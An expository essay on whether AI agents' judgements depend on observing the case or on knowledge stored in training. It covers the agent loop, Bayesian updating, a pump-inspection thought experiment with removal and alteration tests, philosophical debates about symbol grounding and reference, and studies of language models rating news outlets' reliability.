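# Are AI agents' judgements grounded in the world, or only in what the models already know?

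## What an agent's judgement can rest on

An AI agent is a large language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. Large language models are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Agents repair programs, process refunds, read medical images and plan experiments. This work requires judgements about particular cases, such as whether a charge is a duplicate or a pump is about to fail.

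An agent can judge a case by examining it or by reproducing what training taught it about cases of that kind. Most cases are typical, so the two methods usually give the same answer, but they differ when the case is unusual. Researchers disagree about which method agents use and whether either amounts to understanding. A judgement is *grounded* if it depends, through what the agent observes, on the state of the thing being judged, and would have been different if that thing had been different.

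### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold, which is the software around the model, first writes a prompt containing the user's instruction, a list of tools the model may call, and details such as the agent's working folder. The model then produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists files. If it requests a tool, the scaffold runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle ends when the model answers without requesting another tool.

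Anthropic, another AI company, gives an example in the documentation for its agent software. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures. It reads the file and its tests, edits the file, runs the tests again and sees all three pass. Then it reports the repair. Its observations are the failure messages, the contents of the two files and the result of the second run. Everything else that goes into the repair, such as knowledge of how the programming language works and what bugs of this sort tend to look like, comes from the model's training.

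Codex sends the earlier conversation with every new request, so an observation can affect a later step only if it is still in that text. Models can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session nears the limit, the scaffold replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost when this happens, and early observations can be lost in the same way. The agent's trace is the full record of its reasoning, actions and observations.

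Researchers write the loop in a notation that they borrow from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies trial and error. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, define the history h as everything the agent has observed and done so far. Leaving out the rewards that matter for training, it looks like this:

h = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ)

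Each o is an observation and each a is an action. The agent's policy, π, assigns a probability π(a | h) to each possible next action a, given the history h. For an agent built on a language model, Li and colleagues identify π with the model's parameters, the numbers set during training.

In this notation, π contains what training left behind, and h contains what the agent has seen of the present case. The actual state of the world, s, does not appear in π(a | h). It can affect the decision only by producing an observation, which enters the history and so affects the choice of action. The state has no effect on the decision if the sensor is dead and gives the same reading whatever the state of the pump. The same is true if the sensor works but the policy does not depend on the reading, meaning that π(a | h) equals π(a | h′) for any two histories that differ only in the reading.

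### Stored knowledge and observation

In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2026) defines parametric knowledge as what a model acquires in training and holds in its weights. "Stored knowledge" is a plainer name for it. Every judgement needs some stored knowledge, so the open question is whether observation contributed as well. For example, an agent can't interpret a pump's vibration reading without knowing how a healthy pump vibrates.

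Probability theory has a rule for how the two ought to combine. Six, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, state it for an agent that cannot see the state of the world directly:

Q′(s′) ∝ O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) Q(s)

Q(s) is the agent's belief before acting that the state is s, expressed as a probability. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a turns state s into state s′, so the sum is the probability the agent should give to s′ before it observes the result. O(s′, a, o) is the probability of seeing observation o if the new state is s′. Multiplying by O raises the probability of states that make the observation likely and lowers that of the others, and the sign ∝ means that the results must still be rescaled to add up to one. This is Bayes' rule. An observation that is equally likely in every state does not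 change the belief. A state to which the agent gives zero probability stays at zero whatever the agent observes. This is the extreme case of rigidity, which means keeping to stored knowledge when the observations support a different belief. Language models need not carry out this calculation, but it is a standard for judging them.

An agent that starts with good beliefs needs far fewer observations. Six and colleagues had a language model write small programs describing how a game world worked, starting from ten recorded runs, and then revise them against what the agent observed. The method was competitive with standard learning systems that played 330 times as many episodes. Stored knowledge is also a defence against bad evidence. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) point out in *Memory vs. Context?* that people want models to resist false statements planted by an attacker in the material the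 models read.

The knowledge a model gains in training also goes out of date. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of football, where Argentina were world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model whose training ended before that match still has Argentina as champions in its weights. Other errors come from applying general knowledge to a particular environment. *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that a model's prior knowledge often fails to match the environment's actual rules. An agent may also stop investigating too soon because something looks familiar. *MNIST-PRO* (2026), which has agents identify handwritten digits that they can see only in part, hypothesises that a familiar stroke prompts a guess before the agent has seen enough to tell which digit it is.

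Whether a model should rely on a document or on its own knowledge depends on the task. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) imagines a document that names the wrong director for a film. The model should give the wrong name if the user asks what the document states, and the right name if the user asks what the model itself knows. Following the evidence is therefore not quite the same as having a grounded judgement. An agent that believes a forged maintenance log for a pump bases its verdict on what it observed, but not on the pump's actual condition.

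An agent sometimes has to act to get the observations it needs. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) distinguishes actions that advance a task from "epistemic" actions, which improve the evidence for the next choice. Turning a whole Rubik's Cube in the hand, for example, does not bring it closer to being solved, but it reveals a hidden face whose colours the agent could not have worked out from the visible ones. An agent may need to fetch evidence it lacks, rearrange evidence it has, or run an experiment to create new evidence. It must then use what it observes, which *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) treats as a separate ability.

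A correct answer alone does not show whether a model relied on its input or its memory. Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023), in *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, describe a model that is given a passage about Paris and then asked where the Eiffel Tower stands. The answer "Paris" may come from memory, from the passage or from a mixture of the two. To separate these sources, the researchers wrote passages that place the tower in Rome, so that the passage and the model's memory lead to different answers. Research on hallucination, the production of false or unfounded content, makes a similar distinction. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes errors that conflict with facts about the world from errors that depart from the input the model received.

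Actions raise the same difficulty. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, consider an agent that has to refund a duplicate charge. Suppose it looks up one charge, finds $49.99, and refunds a different charge for the same amount. The refund may be permitted and the amount correct, but the agent never checked the facts about the charge it refunded. A careful reader of the trace would catch this mistake. However, the trace records what information the agent had and what it did, which does not establish what the model relied on internally.

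### Three questions about grounding

The word "grounding" covers several different relations. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish five in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Referential grounding connects a word or an internal state to the thing it is about. Sensorimotor grounding connects it to representations of perception and movement, and relational grounding connects it to other words. Communicative grounding is what speakers do to make sure they mean the same thing. Epistemic grounding connects words to information in a knowledge base, and Coelho Mollo and Millière note that a model's own weights may function as one. Monea and colleagues use the word in almost the opposite way, for answers that follow the text given to the model rather than its memory. A model that recalls from memory that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris could therefore count as grounded in the epistemic sense but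 not in Monea and colleagues' sense.

Three questions matter for agents, and each needs its own answer.

- Do the model's words refer to things in the world? This is the question of reference, and it descends from the "symbol grounding problem", the puzzle of how symbols inside a machine could mean anything except to the people who interpret them.
- Does the model hold an accurate picture of how the world works? Such an internal picture, of how some part of the world is arranged and how it changes, is a world model.
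- Does this judgement depend on this case?

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the words of some language models refer to things in the world. Their claim does not cover whether the models understand anything or have any conception of truth. As *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) explains their position, reference does not require direct causal contact with the world, so a model does not need a camera or a body. Some authors connect these questions more closely. *Understanding AI* (2024) argues that language models have an indirect causal connection to the world through human writing, and it takes their world models as the sign of that connection.

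Even so, an agent can do well on one question and badly on another. Suppose an agent reports that pump 37 is sound without having checked it. The report is still about pump 37, and is false if that pump is faulty, so an agent can refer to a thing without having checked it. The agent may even know in detail how bearings wear and seals leak, but apply that knowledge to the typical pump it remembers from training. A very simple agent could instead check each pump without understanding what it measures. If it condemns any pump whose vibration exceeds a fixed limit, its verdicts depend on the case, but it doesn't know why vibration matters and would keep applying the same limit if someone bolted the sensor to the wall.

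Success at a task also does not show whether an agent has a world model. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) observes that developers usually optimise agents to finish in as few steps as possible. This gives an agent little reason to learn about surroundings it does not immediately need.

### A hundred pumps

An agent can be right most of the time without examining the case it is judging, so whether its judgement depends on the case needs a separate test. Suppose 10 of 100 pumps are failing. Agent A never reads the sensors and reports every pump as sound, so it is right 90 times. Agent B reads the sensor on each pump, catches 7 of the 10 failing ones and wrongly reports 2 of the 90 sound ones as failing, so it is right 7 + 88 = 95 times.

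Suppose 10 of 100 pumps are failing. Agent A passes every pump without reading the sensors and scores 90% accuracy, while agent B reads them and scores 95%. The five-point gap understates the value of the readings, because agent A's score depends only on how many pumps are failing. If only 1 were failing, it would score 99%. Without the readings, there is a 10% chance that any given pump is failing. That chance rises to 78% for the pumps agent B condemns, since 7 of those 9 are failing, and falls to about 3% for the pumps it passes, where 3 of 91 are. These figures don't show whether the improvement justifies the expense of reading every sensor.

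We now exchange the readings of the 9 pumps that agent B condemned with those of 9 sound pumps that it passed. We assume that agent B goes by the reading alone.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Failing pumps caught, of 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Sound pumps passed, of 90 | 90 | 88 |
| Correct verdicts, of 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Verdicts that change after the swap, of 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Correct verdicts after the swap, of 100 | 90 | 81 |

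Agent B reverses all 18 verdicts and agent A reverses none. Agent B now flags 9 sound pumps as failing and misses all 10 failing ones, so it becomes less accurate than agent A. Its accuracy falls because it relies on the sensors, which the swap has made misleading.

Counting the failing pumps each agent catches would expose agent A without any swap, because it catches none. The count would not expose an agent that knows old pumps fail more often and flags the oldest ones in the list. With luck, that agent could match agent B's figures. But it would still flag those pumps if they were in perfect order, and swapping the sensor readings would not change any of its verdicts.

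In a removal test, researchers take away an agent's evidence, for instance by unplugging its sensors, and check whether its judgements and their accuracy stay the same. If they do, the agent did not need the evidence to make those judgements.

An alteration test changes one fact about the case, such as the condition of a single bearing, while keeping the evidence available, and checks whether the judgement changes as it should. The swap is a partial version of this test. It shows that agent B's verdicts depend on the readings, but damaging a bearing would also test whether the readings reflect the pump's condition.

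## The case that agents only imitate judgement

Some researchers hold that a language model never judges anything. They argue that it learns in training what people write when they judge, and then produces similar text. One of them wrote in Scientific American, "Where a human judges, a model correlates." The claim applies even to accurate models, since a good imitation of expert verdicts would usually be right.

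Part of the argument is philosophical. Since 1980, philosophers have argued that handling symbols is not enough for meaning. If they are right, it is not enough for judgement either. The rest of the argument is more recent and comes from comparing how models and people reach verdicts on the same cases.

### Symbols without meanings

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined himself carrying out a computer program by hand. He sits in a room and receives questions in Chinese, a language he does not know. He follows rules for matching the symbols by their shape, and his replies are as good as a Chinese speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. A computer running the program does nothing more than he does, so he concludes that it does not understand Chinese either.

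Searle's argument has two premises. One, which the Chinese room supports, is that running a program is never enough by itself for intentionality, the property of being about something. The other, which he takes to be an empirical fact, is that intentionality in people and animals comes from causal features of the brain. He infers that nobody could create a mind just by designing programs, and that a machine with a mind would need causal powers equal to the brain's.

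The psychologist Stevan Harnad gave the difficulty its usual name in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every entry explains unfamiliar symbols with more unfamiliar symbols, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. Code-breakers manage something similar because they can draw on a language they already speak and on their experience of the world. Harnad thinks nobody could learn a first language this way, even with access to everything ever written in Chinese.

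His argument has three premises:

- A symbol system combines its symbols by rules that respond only to their shape.
- A definition connects a symbol only to other symbols.
- A symbol means something to the system itself only if something other than symbols connects it to what it stands for.

Any meaning the symbols seem to have therefore comes from the people who interpret them, just as readers give meaning to the marks in a book.

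Harnad thought the problem could be solved, and proposed that basic words get their meaning through the senses. Someone who looks at horses forms internal copies of the shapes that horses cast on the retina, and learns which features distinguish a horse from a mule or a donkey. The word "horse" names whatever has those features. If they learn "stripes" the same way, they can recognise a zebra at first sight from the description "a horse with stripes". Only some words need a direct connection to the senses, and *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) examines how many a person must learn this way before definitions can supply the rest.

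Harnad was criticising AI that followed explicit rules. He did not count neural networks as symbol systems, and suggested them as the mechanism that learns to recognise horses. Language models are neural networks, so his first premise does not cover them as it stands. Extending his argument to them requires a further premise about what they learn from. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that Searle, unlike Harnad, aimed his criticism at neural networks too.

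### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, supply that premise. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers use the expressions to get across. To understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it. Intents concern things outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open. Text contains the expressions without the intents, and Bender and Koller argue that this is too little information for a learner to work out how the two are related. They conclude that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, however much text it receives.

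They illustrate this with a story in which two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at detecting patterns and in time learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A itself. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it sends a compliment that B often used after similar messages. A accepts the reply because A reads meaning into it. Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon with only a few sticks, and the octopus can't give a useful answer.

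The disputed step in the argument is the claim that text carries too little information. People write about the world they live in, so the patterns in their writing partly reflect how the world is arranged. Bender and Koller accept that models learn a useful reflection of meaning, but they argue that the octopus in their thought experiment would have to memorise infinitely many messages and replies, because people always have new things to say. This assumes that a system that hasn't learned meaning can only memorise, but a system that generalises from patterns would not need a stored reply for every message.

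Bender and Koller also predicted that a system trained only on text would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. When they gave the bear problem to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible advice on such problems, but this doesn't refute the argument, because developers no longer train models on text alone. They also write that if systems trained on separate texts in two languages learned to translate accurately, one consequence might be that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If someone gives the same answer for every task, their thesis can't be tested by how well systems perform.

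### Reckoning and judgment

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith argues that a system could use words meaningfully and still not judge. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he distinguishes reckoning, the calculation and pattern-matching at which computers excel, from judgment. Judgment is careful thought that suits the situation and comes from someone who takes responsibility for getting it right.

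For Smith, judgement requires a commitment to the world, because the thing a judgement is about determines whether it is correct. A person who judges that a pump is sound takes the pump to be a real object, which may differ from every reading and description of it. If the gauge gives an impossible reading, the person suspects the gauge. Smith argues that a system which only processes representations can detect when two of them conflict, but does not treat the actual pump as the standard for whether either is correct.

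A stake in the outcome gives people a reason to keep to this standard. Checking takes effort, and people can usually give a plausible answer without it, but someone who cares whether the pump fails has a reason to go on checking. Smith takes up the philosopher John Haugeland's complaint that computers don't give a damn. Smith's practical worry is that people will hand work that needs judgment to systems that only reckon, and will come to expect no more than reckoning from one another.

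Researchers could test part of this requirement by giving an agent an impossible reading and seeing whether it investigates the sensor. It is harder to test whether the agent has a stake in the outcome, and a verdict can be good without one. An engineer who doesn't care about a pump may still read its gauge correctly, and would have reached a different verdict if the pump had been failing. Smith's "judgment" therefore requires more than a grounded judgement does.

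### Rating the news

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) looked for imitation in practice. They first compared six language models' ratings of news outlets with those of NewsGuard, whose professional raters assess outlets on accuracy, transparency and editorial standards. The models were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Maverick. Newer models have since overtaken all six. Each model received the homepage text of 2,286 English-language news sites and labelled each site reliable or unreliable. The researchers did not define either word. NewsGuard rated 1,188 of the sites reliable and 1,098 unreliable.

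The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97% of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable sites. GPT-4o mini labelled 32% of these unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. The results were similar when the models were compared with a second service, Media Bias/Fact Check, on 916 of the sites. The models were often more than 90% accurate on sites with low or high credibility, but GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick each labelled about three-quarters of the sites in the middle unreliable.

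The models mislabelled reliable outlets on the right as "unreliable" more often than reliable outlets in the centre or on the left. Loru and colleagues think this is probably because extremist language and misinformation often occur together in training data, which leads the models to confuse legitimate right-leaning journalism with conspiracy sites. The keywords that the models gave for their verdicts fit this explanation. "Trump", "Biden" and "deep state" recurred for unreliable sites, although keywords that summarised the content were much the same for reliable and unreliable sites. But a model's stated reasons are only indirect evidence of what produced its verdict.

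The researchers also tested the models by giving them a site's web address without its homepage. They measured agreement with the experts by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of the cases a model picks out are correct with how many of the correct cases it finds. Gemini scored 0.86 with the homepage and 0.78 without it, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.79 and 0.77. Most of the agreement therefore did not require the page. The models may have known the outlets' reputations from training, or guessed from the names.

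This is the study's best evidence that the models were recalling verdicts. But it shows only what they could do without the page, and they may still have used the page when they had it. Gemini's higher score suggests that it used the page. The two scores also do not show how many individual verdicts changed.

To compare agents with lay people, the researchers built a team of agents on a single model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. One agent chose five of six criteria and ranked them by importance. Two more fetched a news outlet's homepage and up to two articles. Five others each rated the outlet on one criterion, from 1 to 5, and explained the rating in writing. A final agent read their assessments and gave the verdict. Fifty Italian speakers without training in fact-checking followed the same steps in a laboratory, each rating six Italian outlets. The participants rated 37 outlets in total, and the agents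 could open the pages of 27 of them.

The agents identified every unreliable outlet but often labelled reliable ones unreliable too. The participants' verdicts were almost unrelated to NewsGuard's. Of the outlets that the participants considered reliable, the agents labelled 77% unreliable.

Agents and people both nearly always ranked factual accuracy first. The agents also consistently put ownership transparency (whether a site discloses its owners and funding) among their top three criteria, but people rarely chose it and often ranked it last. People gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing.

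Loru and colleagues conclude that the models' agreement with experts hides a different process, based on word associations and statistical expectations. They call the result *epistemia*, "the illusion of knowledge emerging when surface plausibility replaces verification".

The difference in criteria does not support that conclusion. Professional fact-checkers also look into who owns an outlet, so on this point the agents resembled the experts more than the lay participants did. If using different criteria from lay people meant lacking judgement, the fact-checkers would lack it too. But the agents' success with unreliable outlets does not prove that they were judging, since an agent that rated nearly every outlet unreliable would also identify all of them.

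The study also didn't measure the reasoning behind the shared first choice. Loru and colleagues suggest that people put accuracy first through deliberate thought, and that models do so through associations learned in training. They also cite research in which people judged credibility by surface cues. The agents ranked the criteria before they saw any of the outlet's pages, so the ranking can't show how they used what they read afterwards. Researchers could test this by deleting the owner's name from a copy of a site, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the ownership rating falls.

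### Seven differences

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) develops epistemia into a general theory. It divides human judgement into seven stages and claims that language models do something different at each. Quattrociocchi also worked on the news study.

| Difference | People | Language models, according to Quattrociocchi and colleagues |
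|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Begin with perception and social experience | Begin with text |
| Parsing | Recognise objects, people and intentions in a situation | Cut text into short pieces called tokens |
| Experience | Draw on remembered events, intuitive physics and psychology, and learned concepts | Draw on statistical associations between words |
| Motivation | Have emotions, goals and values | Have no aims of their own |
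| Causality | Reason about causes and about what would have happened otherwise | Rely on surface correlations |
| Metacognition | Notice uncertainty and can withhold judgement | Must always produce an answer |
| Value | Express their identity and morality, and face consequences | Predict the next token, with nothing at stake |

The table rests on an account of how models produce text. Given all the text so far, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one and repeats. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe this as a random walk through a network of words. They argue that the procedure separates likely continuations from unlikely ones, but not true ones from false ones.

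This description is compatible with a grounded judgement. P(w | c) has the same form as an agent's policy, π(a | h), which gives the probability of an action a after a history h. For an agent, the context includes sensor readings and test results. If "failing" becomes more likely when the vibration reading rises, the verdict depends on the pump, even though the model produced it by predicting a token. An agent that ignored the reading would also be predicting tokens, so the random walk describes both agents equally well and can't show which agent's verdict depends on the pump.

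Some rows of the table compare unlike things. Cutting text into tokens is only the first step of a model's processing, whereas the brain recognises people and intentions only after a great deal of processing. A fairer comparison would be between tokens and the signals that leave the retina.

Evidence from news ratings also counts against the claim that models must always answer. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2024) audited eight models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The larger ones more often responded that they had too little information to rate an outlet. Quattrociocchi and colleagues regard such responses as mere wording, with no internal sense of confidence behind them. Researchers can test this by checking whether a model declines mainly when it would otherwise be wrong.

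The theory also changes the meaning of epistemia, which in the news study was an illusion that arises when plausibility replaces verification. Quattrociocchi and colleagues make it a structural condition that persists even when the answers are accurate and the stated confidence is appropriate. They think the harm is that users receive a finished answer and stop evaluating evidence for themselves. That could happen with any fluent source, including a human expert who had examined the case thoroughly. This risk gives users a reason to ask for the evidence, but it doesn't establish how the source reached its verdict.

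### Borrowed meaning

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that language models get round the symbol grounding problem, rather than solve it, by using text whose human authors had already solved it. This would explain how a system without grounding could be right so often.

The analysis uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects and the mappings between them. It compares two routes from a person's situation h to a set of statements about the world. On the human route, the person consults reliable material and interprets it, which yields the set P_human(h). On the machine route, the person writes a prompt, a model produces an output, and the person interprets that output, which yields P_AI(h). The model's answer is sound if

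P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

This means that a well-informed person could have drawn every statement in the answer from the material. Anything extra counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. Floridi and colleagues give the example of a customer-service chatbot at the payments company Klarna that answers a question about programming. The answer may be correct, but nothing in Klarna's material supports it.

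A further mapping, x: H → W, represents experience. It runs directly from people's situations, H, to the world, W, and the machine route does not include it.

1. People connect words to things by perceiving them, by acting on them, and by belonging to a community that holds speakers responsible for what they claim.
2. A model trained on what people write learns patterns in their descriptions. It learns that people say Paris is the capital of France, which is different from learning that Paris is the capital.
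3. People then read the model's output as a claim about Paris, and in doing so supply the connection to the city.

Floridi and colleagues write that "inheritance is not possession", meaning that a model benefits from the contact that the writers of its training text had with the world but has none itself. They give the same answer to philosophers who argue that a model's internal states can refer to things, saying that any such link comes from the human text.

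The mathematics makes these claims precise but does not prove them. Floridi and colleagues drew the diagram with no experience in the machine route, which assumes the point in dispute. Most people know about distant cities and past centuries from other people's words, so learning that way can't be the whole objection. Floridi and colleagues accept that people can learn about Paris from reliable documents. On their account, people differ from the machine because they have experience of other things and are accountable for what they say.

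### Systems that see, search and act

The octopus argument has the narrowest scope, because Bender and Koller restrict it to systems that learn from text alone. They allow that a system could learn some meaning from photographs paired with text or from records of how conversations turned out. They also argue that a model trained only on the text of programs would not learn what the programs do unless it could use unit tests, which state the output that a piece of code should produce for a given input. A coding agent goes further, because it runs programs and sees the results. The argument could still apply to an agent whose model learned only from text and was given tools afterwards.

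Harnad would not accept a camera alone as a solution, since he criticised the idea that a finished symbol system need only be connected to a few devices to see the world. He proposed a behavioural test of whether the system can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. In his view, a machine with the full human range of these abilities, in the physical world as well as in conversation, would be grounded. He also limited the problem to theories of the mind. If a symbol system does everything an engineer needs, he saw no reason to demand that its symbols have meaning of their own.

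Searle's argument also applies to agents with sensors. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) describes his view that cameras and microphones would give the man in the room "just more Chinese". He would receive the images as more symbols and match them by shape as before. Adding sensors and tools also doesn't give an agent the stake that Smith requires, or remove the differences in motivation and value that Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe.

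Floridi and colleagues likewise extend their argument to robots, to models that process images, and to agents that use search engines and databases. They write that tool outputs are still content, and that a camera image is a representation people made with a device. They leave open whether a much richer connection to the world could count as grounding.

Classing everything an agent receives as human content is hard to defend when the agent reads a sensor. Floridi and colleagues define content as text written by people, but nobody wrote the vibration reading that pump 37 gave a minute ago, and nobody knew it beforehand. The agent needs human writing to interpret the number. Yet if the bearing wears, the number changes, and the agent's verdict can change with it even if nobody has described the bearing. Floridi and colleagues would answer that the agent processes a representation and does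 not experience the pump. An engineer who reads the number on a screen in another building is in the same position, although the engineer has handled other pumps.

The remaining arguments against such agents are that they lack experience, causal powers like the brain's, or a stake in the outcome. An agent could lack all three and still change its verdict when the bearing wears. However, an agent that has instruments may still collect a laboratory result and then ignore it.

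## The case that agents' judgements are about the world

According to the imitation argument, human writing stands between a language model and the world. Opponents of the argument think this writing connects the model to the world, so that the model's words can refer to things. Some philosophers claim only this. Others also claim that models understand what they write, or that they believe, know and intend things.

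### What reference requires

Coelho Mollo and Millière restate Harnad's problem for neural networks. A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then does arithmetic on the vectors. This only produces more vectors, just as Harnad's dictionary learner went from symbols to more symbols. In both cases, readers might be supplying all the meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the vectors also have *intrinsic* meaning, which would remain even if nobody interpreted them.

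They take their answer from theories of how brain states can be about things. According to these theories, to be about a thing, a state must carry information about it, and the system must use the state for that information. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. Some cells in the visual part of the brain respond when an edge is in view, and later stages of processing use their responses to find objects such as food.

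Carrying information about something is not enough to represent it, because a representation can be wrong. Smoke carries information about fire, but smoke without a fire is not an error. When a cell that detects edges fires at an optical illusion, its firing is an error, because evolution preserved such cells for detecting edges. Hearts likewise have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts kept animals alive by pumping it. A state's function therefore comes from its history, and it sets a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation.

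The whole argument has four steps:

1. An internal state refers to a thing if it carries information about the thing, the system uses that information, and the state has the function of carrying it.
2. Human writing carries information about the world, and a model that learns from it acquires states that carry some of the same information.
3. Training preserves some of these states because they carry that information, which makes carrying it their function.
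4. Some of the model's internal states therefore refer to things in the world, and so do the words they help to produce.

### Contact through other people's words

The second step relies on the fact that patterns in text partly follow patterns in the world. Even word order does this, since people tend to report events in the order they happened. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare a model's position with that of someone who relies on testimony. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because their use of the word goes back through books and teachers to people who have handled it. A model's use of the word also goes back to those people, through the text it learned from.

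Floridi and colleagues would say that the model only inherits this contact with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a state has a meaning is a separate question from how it got that meaning. They accept that people also have direct contact with many things, while a model that learns only from text has direct contact with none. Harnad considers this difference decisive because he thinks every learner must connect some words to things through its own senses. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that the chain must reach the world, but they allow it to run through somebody else's senses. The two sides disagree about what reference is, so a better-performing model would not settle the dispute.

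*Understanding AI* treats grounding as a matter of degree and distinguishes three kinds. Functional grounding comes from the role a state plays in the system, social grounding from a place in a community of speakers, and causal grounding from causal contact with things. The paper rates language models' functional grounding as decent, their social grounding as weak and their causal grounding as indirect. People's grounding varies too, and newborn babies have little or none. The paper concludes that models already understand language in an elementary sense, which is a stronger claim than Coelho Mollo and Millière make.

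A model could inherit more than a link between a name and a thing. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* points out that a competent speaker can use "Paris" for the capital of France and the home of the Louvre, can distinguish it from Paris, Texas, and can accept correction. It calls this organised set of uses, contrasts and corrections a *referential profile*. People build their profiles partly from perception and memory. A model has only the traces that people's profiles leave in text, but it meets those traces again and again in different contexts. The paper describes the route as a chain:

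world → human practice → language → training data → parameters → internal state → output

The context then selects a profile, so "Paris is the capital of" should activate one and "Paris, Texas, is" another. The paper suggests that many hallucinations occur when the wrong profile becomes active, which would explain why false answers can be so fluent and detailed. It calls this kind of reference derivative, since it depends on human reference, and says it falls short of human understanding.

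### How training could supply a function

The third step of the argument is harder to defend, because a model first learns by predicting the next token. A prediction succeeds if it matches the text, whether the text is true or false. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that predicting text is the model's immediate function, but they argue that its internal states can acquire further functions that concern the world.

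Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument concerns the next stage of training, in which people compare pairs of answers and developers adjust the model towards the preferred ones. They imagine raters who always prefer the answer with more truths and fewer falsehoods. Training then strengthens the internal states that help produce true answers. Those states persist because they track facts, so tracking facts becomes their function. The argument doesn't require the model to be accurate, because a state whose function is to track Paris is still about Paris even when it is wrong.

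The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that it would be odd if meaning depended on a relatively minor stage of training, since models are already impressive before it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and referring to things are separate matters, and that many simple animals have internal states that refer to things. They add that a brief stage of training can introduce a new standard of correctness even if it adds little ability.

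A more serious difficulty is that real raters prefer answers they believe to be true. If raters share a false belief, training strengthens the states that produce the false answer. Those states might then have the function of tracking what raters accept rather than what is true. The imagined raters avoid this problem only because they never make mistakes.

Training on results avoids some of the difficulty. When developers reward a coding agent for programs that pass their tests, the outcome depends on what the program does, not on a rater's opinion. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar point about models that developers train further to control a robot's movements, where success depends on physical objects. But in SayCan, a system from 2022, the language model breaks instructions into steps for a robot and never learns from whether the robot succeeds. On their account, the robot's body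 adds nothing to what that model's words refer to. The same would hold for an agent whose developers add tools after training and never train it on the results.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that predicting text can be enough. People can describe any situation in a vast number of ways. A model that represents the situation can therefore predict the descriptions more efficiently than one that memorises them, and training may favour the more efficient solution. They expect this only in limited domains such as board games, where fixed rules govern everything in the text.

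If an untrained model's random parameters happened to match a trained model's exactly, the two would respond to every prompt in the same way. But on Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, the untrained model's states would refer to nothing, because it would have no history. They accept this odd result, and philosophers have long discussed a similar case about a human being. It follows that no test of an agent's verdicts can show whether its words refer in the theory's sense.

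### From answering to knowing

In *Going Whole Hog*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) argue that systems such as ChatGPT have understanding, beliefs, knowledge, desires and intentions, though they leave consciousness aside. They take ordinary descriptions of these systems literally, such as that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions. They then argue that answering a question implies knowledge, knowledge implies belief, and action implies intention. Anyone who accepts that ChatGPT answers questions therefore has reason to accept that it has these other mental states too.

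Cappelen and Dever think it is a fallacy to reply, as critics often do, that the system is just a next-token predictor, because a true description of the parts doesn't rule out a true description of the whole. A person, for example, is a collection of cells and also has beliefs. The critic has to show that a system can't both predict tokens and believe things. Cappelen and Dever answer other objections by comparing models with people. When critics say that models lack something thought requires, such as the right kind of body, Cappelen and Dever argue either that models have it or that thought doesn't require it. They add that hallucinations and poor planning don't rule out a mind, since people make such mistakes too.

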